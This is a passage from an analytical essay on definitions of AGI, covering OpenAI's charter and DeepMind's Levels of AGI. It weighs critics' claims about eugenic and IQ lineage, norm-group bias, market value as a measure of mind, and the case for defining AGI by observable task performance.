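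A critic could extend the argument by pointing to personal connections. Legg suggested the name AGI and later helped write the Levels. The charter's wording resembles Müller and Bostrom's survey question about when machines could do most human professions, and Bostrom is a central figure in Gebru and Torres's history. But someone at a pension fund with no interest in heredity or IQ could have asked the same question.

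The first step, about testing, is more relevant to definitions, and it seems partly right. A hospital can test a general system on its intended job, such as transcribing doctors' notes, and DeepMind tests its models for particular dangerous skills. But nobody can test every use. A system that met the charter's definition would be good at most kinds of paid work, so people would use it in thousands of ways that its developer had never tested. This is a serious safety problem, but it has nothing to do with intelligence testing.

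### Does any definition use IQ or rank groups of people?

| Definition | IQ or an intelligence test? | A general factor of intelligence? | A ranking of people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter definition | No | No | No, it treats "humans" as one group |
| Sufficient AGI | No | No | No |
| Levels of AGI | No | No | Only of skilled adults, separately for each task |

None of the definitions ranks races, sexes or nations. DeepMind's separates skilled from unskilled people, but those groups change with the task, so it doesn't rank plumbers above or below translators.

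DeepMind uses "generality" to mean only a range of tasks, though the word resembles the name of *g*, the general factor of intelligence. A system could be general in DeepMind's sense even if its skill at law were unrelated to its skill at mathematics.

Some AI researchers have applied the idea of *g* to machines. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe work from 2021 that looked for a general factor by running a factor analysis on machines' test results. They object that factor analysis can show that a single hidden cause would explain a pattern of scores, but can't rule out other causes. This criticism doesn't affect the three company definitions, which make no claim about hidden causes. It is more relevant to Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, because they started from a theory with *g* at the top.

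Another old complaint about IQ tests could apply to DeepMind's scale. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that intelligence is what the tests test, because he worried that psychologists had replaced a rich idea with whatever they could measure. If DeepMind builds its benchmark, AGI could similarly become whatever the benchmark tests. Morris and colleagues try to prevent this by asking for tasks that people value in real life. This objection applies less to the charter, because paid work exists whether or not anybody writes a test of it.

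### Does comparing machines with people carry over the old assumptions?

Eugenicists assumed that intelligence was largely inherited, that one ranking could capture it, and that people near the bottom should have fewer children or none. To compare a machine with people, testers only have to be able to rank people's performances on a task. Someone can say that a crane lifts more than any weightlifter without taking a view on who should have children.

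Bias in a human test can still affect the machine's rating. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention an objection from disability advocates that standardized tests ignore how disabled people perform in ordinary settings, where they may have help or equipment. Suppose testers compare an AI system with 200 translators, a few of whom are nearly blind and normally use screen-reading software. With the software allowed, the system beats 178 of the 200, so it is at the 89th percentile and rated Competent. If the testers unfairly ban the software, four of the translators who rely on it fall below the system, which then beats 182 and is rated Expert at the 91st percentile.

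Like psychometric tests, DeepMind's scale also tests individuals by themselves. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues contrast this with Bostrom's view that the relevant comparison includes collective intelligence, such as that of a firm or even all of humanity. An accountant who gets stuck on a tax question usually phones a colleague. If she had to take the test alone, an AI system could outscore her and still do worse than her office. This matters for much of the work that companies hope to automate, though hardly for chess, where players work alone.

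Both faults can arise without anyone believing in eugenics. They are familiar problems with choosing a norm group and test conditions, and testers could fix them by letting people work with their usual tools and colleagues.

### A scale of worth without IQ

A more careful critic could make the argument without relying on IQ. *The Problem with Intelligence* describes how people used the idea of intelligence to justify dominance, including men's power over women, colonial rule and scientific racism. Much of this happened before IQ tests existed. On this view, the harmful part was inferring that more intelligent people are entitled to rule, and people can make the same inference from any measure of ability.

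Suppose a government accepts that AI systems now outperform people at most economically valuable work, and a minister argues that people whose work is worth less than a machine's electricity should have less say in how the country is run. His argument depends on a ranking and the belief that a higher rank makes someone more deserving, and the ranking doesn't have to come from an IQ test.

Critics can also question whether minds can be ranked by intelligence. According to *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, people who predict an "intelligence explosion" often assume that minds can be ranked in a single order from less to more intelligent, with humans as an important benchmark. If minds differ in too many ways to be ranked like this, "above human level" may not mean much. The charter and the Levels are somewhat vulnerable to this objection because both reduce performance on very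 different tasks to one result.

But none of the three definitions includes the minister's belief about who deserves what. The charter commits OpenAI to making AGI benefit everyone, and Altman and Brockman have since argued that people must remain in control of the future. Whether or not OpenAI keeps these promises, they are contrary to the minister's conclusion.

Critics could answer that measures change what people care about, whatever their designers intended. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite research on how common standards, such as grain grades and university rankings, shape the things they measure. A university trying to move up a ranking may neglect what the ranking leaves out. Years of headlines about AI outperforming people at paid work could plausibly make people without paid work seem less valuable. But that is a prediction about public attitudes, and we can't estimate the size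 of the effect from the evidence on universities.

An idea's origin also doesn't determine how it is used now. Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", introduced the word "percentile" in 1885. DeepMind's percentile scale therefore has a more direct connection to the founder of eugenics than most of the connections Gebru and Torres describe. But pediatricians also use percentiles to notice when a baby isn't gaining enough weight, and Galton's eugenics program doesn't affect the result.

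This doesn't answer the whole argument, because Gebru and Torres also claim that discriminatory attitudes are still present. An ugly history is a good reason to look for such attitudes in a definition. But to show that they have affected the definition, a critic would need to find something it gets wrong because of them, as in the case of the translators.

### Market value as a measure of mind

A separate criticism applies much better to OpenAI's charter. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call intelligence a "thick" concept, meaning that the word both describes and evaluates. Calling a child clever, for example, describes her and praises her. Anyone who defines intelligence therefore has to decide which abilities are worth having. The charter defines AGI by ability at economically valuable work, which, they argue, assumes that other kinds of work are less valuable. They find the same values in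 Suleyman's $1 million test and Nilsson's employment test.

Market value is a poor guide to the quality of a mind. Emily Dickinson published only a handful of her poems and earned almost nothing from them, but her poems became far more valuable commercially after her death, and publishers have sold them for more than a century. Unpaid work, such as raising one's own children, presents the same problem on a much larger scale.

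Work can also have a high price while benefiting only the seller. Suppose an AI system is better than any human at selling people loans they can't afford. Its sales would count towards the charter's definition, and refusing to make them would make it a worse salesman. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues notice this pattern in many accounts of AI, which treat intelligence as skill at reaching goals and leave out the ability to judge whether a goal is worth reaching.

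Some intelligence researchers would object on different grounds. *Defining Intelligence* concludes that the evidence supports "artificial achievement and expertise" more than artificial intelligence. A student who has memorized a thousand solved problems may do as well in an exam as one who can work out the answers, but only the second will cope when the problems change. A definition based on existing work could reward either kind of ability. This conclusion about AI systems may already be out of date, given how quickly Astra learned unfamiliar games on ARC-AGI-3, but the distinction between achievement and intelligence still applies to the charter.

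OpenAI could fairly reply that it wanted a name for the point at which AI transforms the economy, not a theory of the mind. Replacing "artificial general intelligence" with "very capable automation" would leave the charter's test unchanged. If so, the critics' complaint is mostly about the name. It is still reasonable, because most people who hear that a company has built a general intelligence will think they have learned something about a mind.

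The profit condition is the least vulnerable to this criticism because its main purpose was to protect an investor, even though it looks like the crudest case of equating intelligence with money.

### The less obvious choices in DeepMind's scale

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say DeepMind's scale isn't neutral either, even though it counts social and artistic value as well as economic value. Morris and colleagues present it as a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress, but these purposes may need different scales. Someone worried about chemical weapons cares about one skill and has little use for an average over "most" tasks. Someone worried about unfair hiring would want different tests.

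Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are also puzzled that DeepMind leaves out physical tasks, which are no harder to measure than mental ones. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak once proposed a test in which a machine must enter an ordinary American home and make coffee. A system could fail this test and still count as a Superhuman AGI under DeepMind's rules. Leaving out physical tasks also affects whose skills count, since a lawyer's best work adds a lot to the human side of the comparison and a hotel cleaner's adds nothing.

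Transport researchers have made a similar criticism of the driving automation levels that inspired DeepMind's scale. They argued that the levels, which engineers presented as a way to simplify communication, also promoted one expert-led vision of the future, in which cars drive themselves. A scale from "Emerging" to "Superhuman" could likewise give the impression that everyone should aim for the top level. Because DeepMind is trying to build AGI, its scale is more open to this criticism than hurricane categories, which defenders might cite as a scale whose top level nobody wants.

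Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think every definition of AGI has to make value choices, so they don't regard these choices as a flaw. They want people to state them openly and argue about them. The charter does rather well by that standard, since they call it perhaps the most explicit of the definitions about its values. The values in DeepMind's definition are broader but harder to see.

### Why define AGI by what people can observe?

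Defenders of these definitions prefer tasks to theories of the mind for a good practical reason: people can watch a system do a task. Two people who disagree about whether a system understands bookkeeping can still give it a company's books and check the result. Morris and colleagues also avoided a definition based on internal processes because researchers knew little about how AI systems worked internally, which would have made it hard to apply. They were open to adding such processes later if researchers learned to identify them.

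Defining AGI by performance also avoids the question of consciousness, which philosophers have debated for centuries without agreeing on a test. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues worry that leaving consciousness out of the definition steers research money elsewhere, and cite a researcher who knew of no grants offered in 2023 for studying consciousness in AI. "Levels of AGI" can't have caused that shortage, because it came out in November of that year. Consciousness may matter a great deal for how people should treat AI systems, but researchers can study it without making it part of the definition of AGI.

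Many policymakers also need to know about observable performance. A labor minister deciding whether to retrain 50,000 bookkeepers has to find out whether AI can keep books, how well and at what cost, but doesn't need to know whether it has a mind. The charter's focus on paid work helps here, although the minister would learn more from results for bookkeeping than from a verdict about "most" work.

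That is close to what the critics recommend. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), a later position paper by Blili-Hamelin and others, urges researchers to pursue many specific goals instead of one, and to include more disciplines and communities in choosing them. For DeepMind's unfinished benchmark, this could mean asking nurses and translators which parts of their work a test should include. If the field does need one shared goal, the paper proposes "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is even harder to measure than outperforming them. Specific goals, such as catching more cancers in mammograms without more false alarms, avoid that problem. But the minister couldn't learn from them how much of all work AI can do, and she would still have to decide which work to count.
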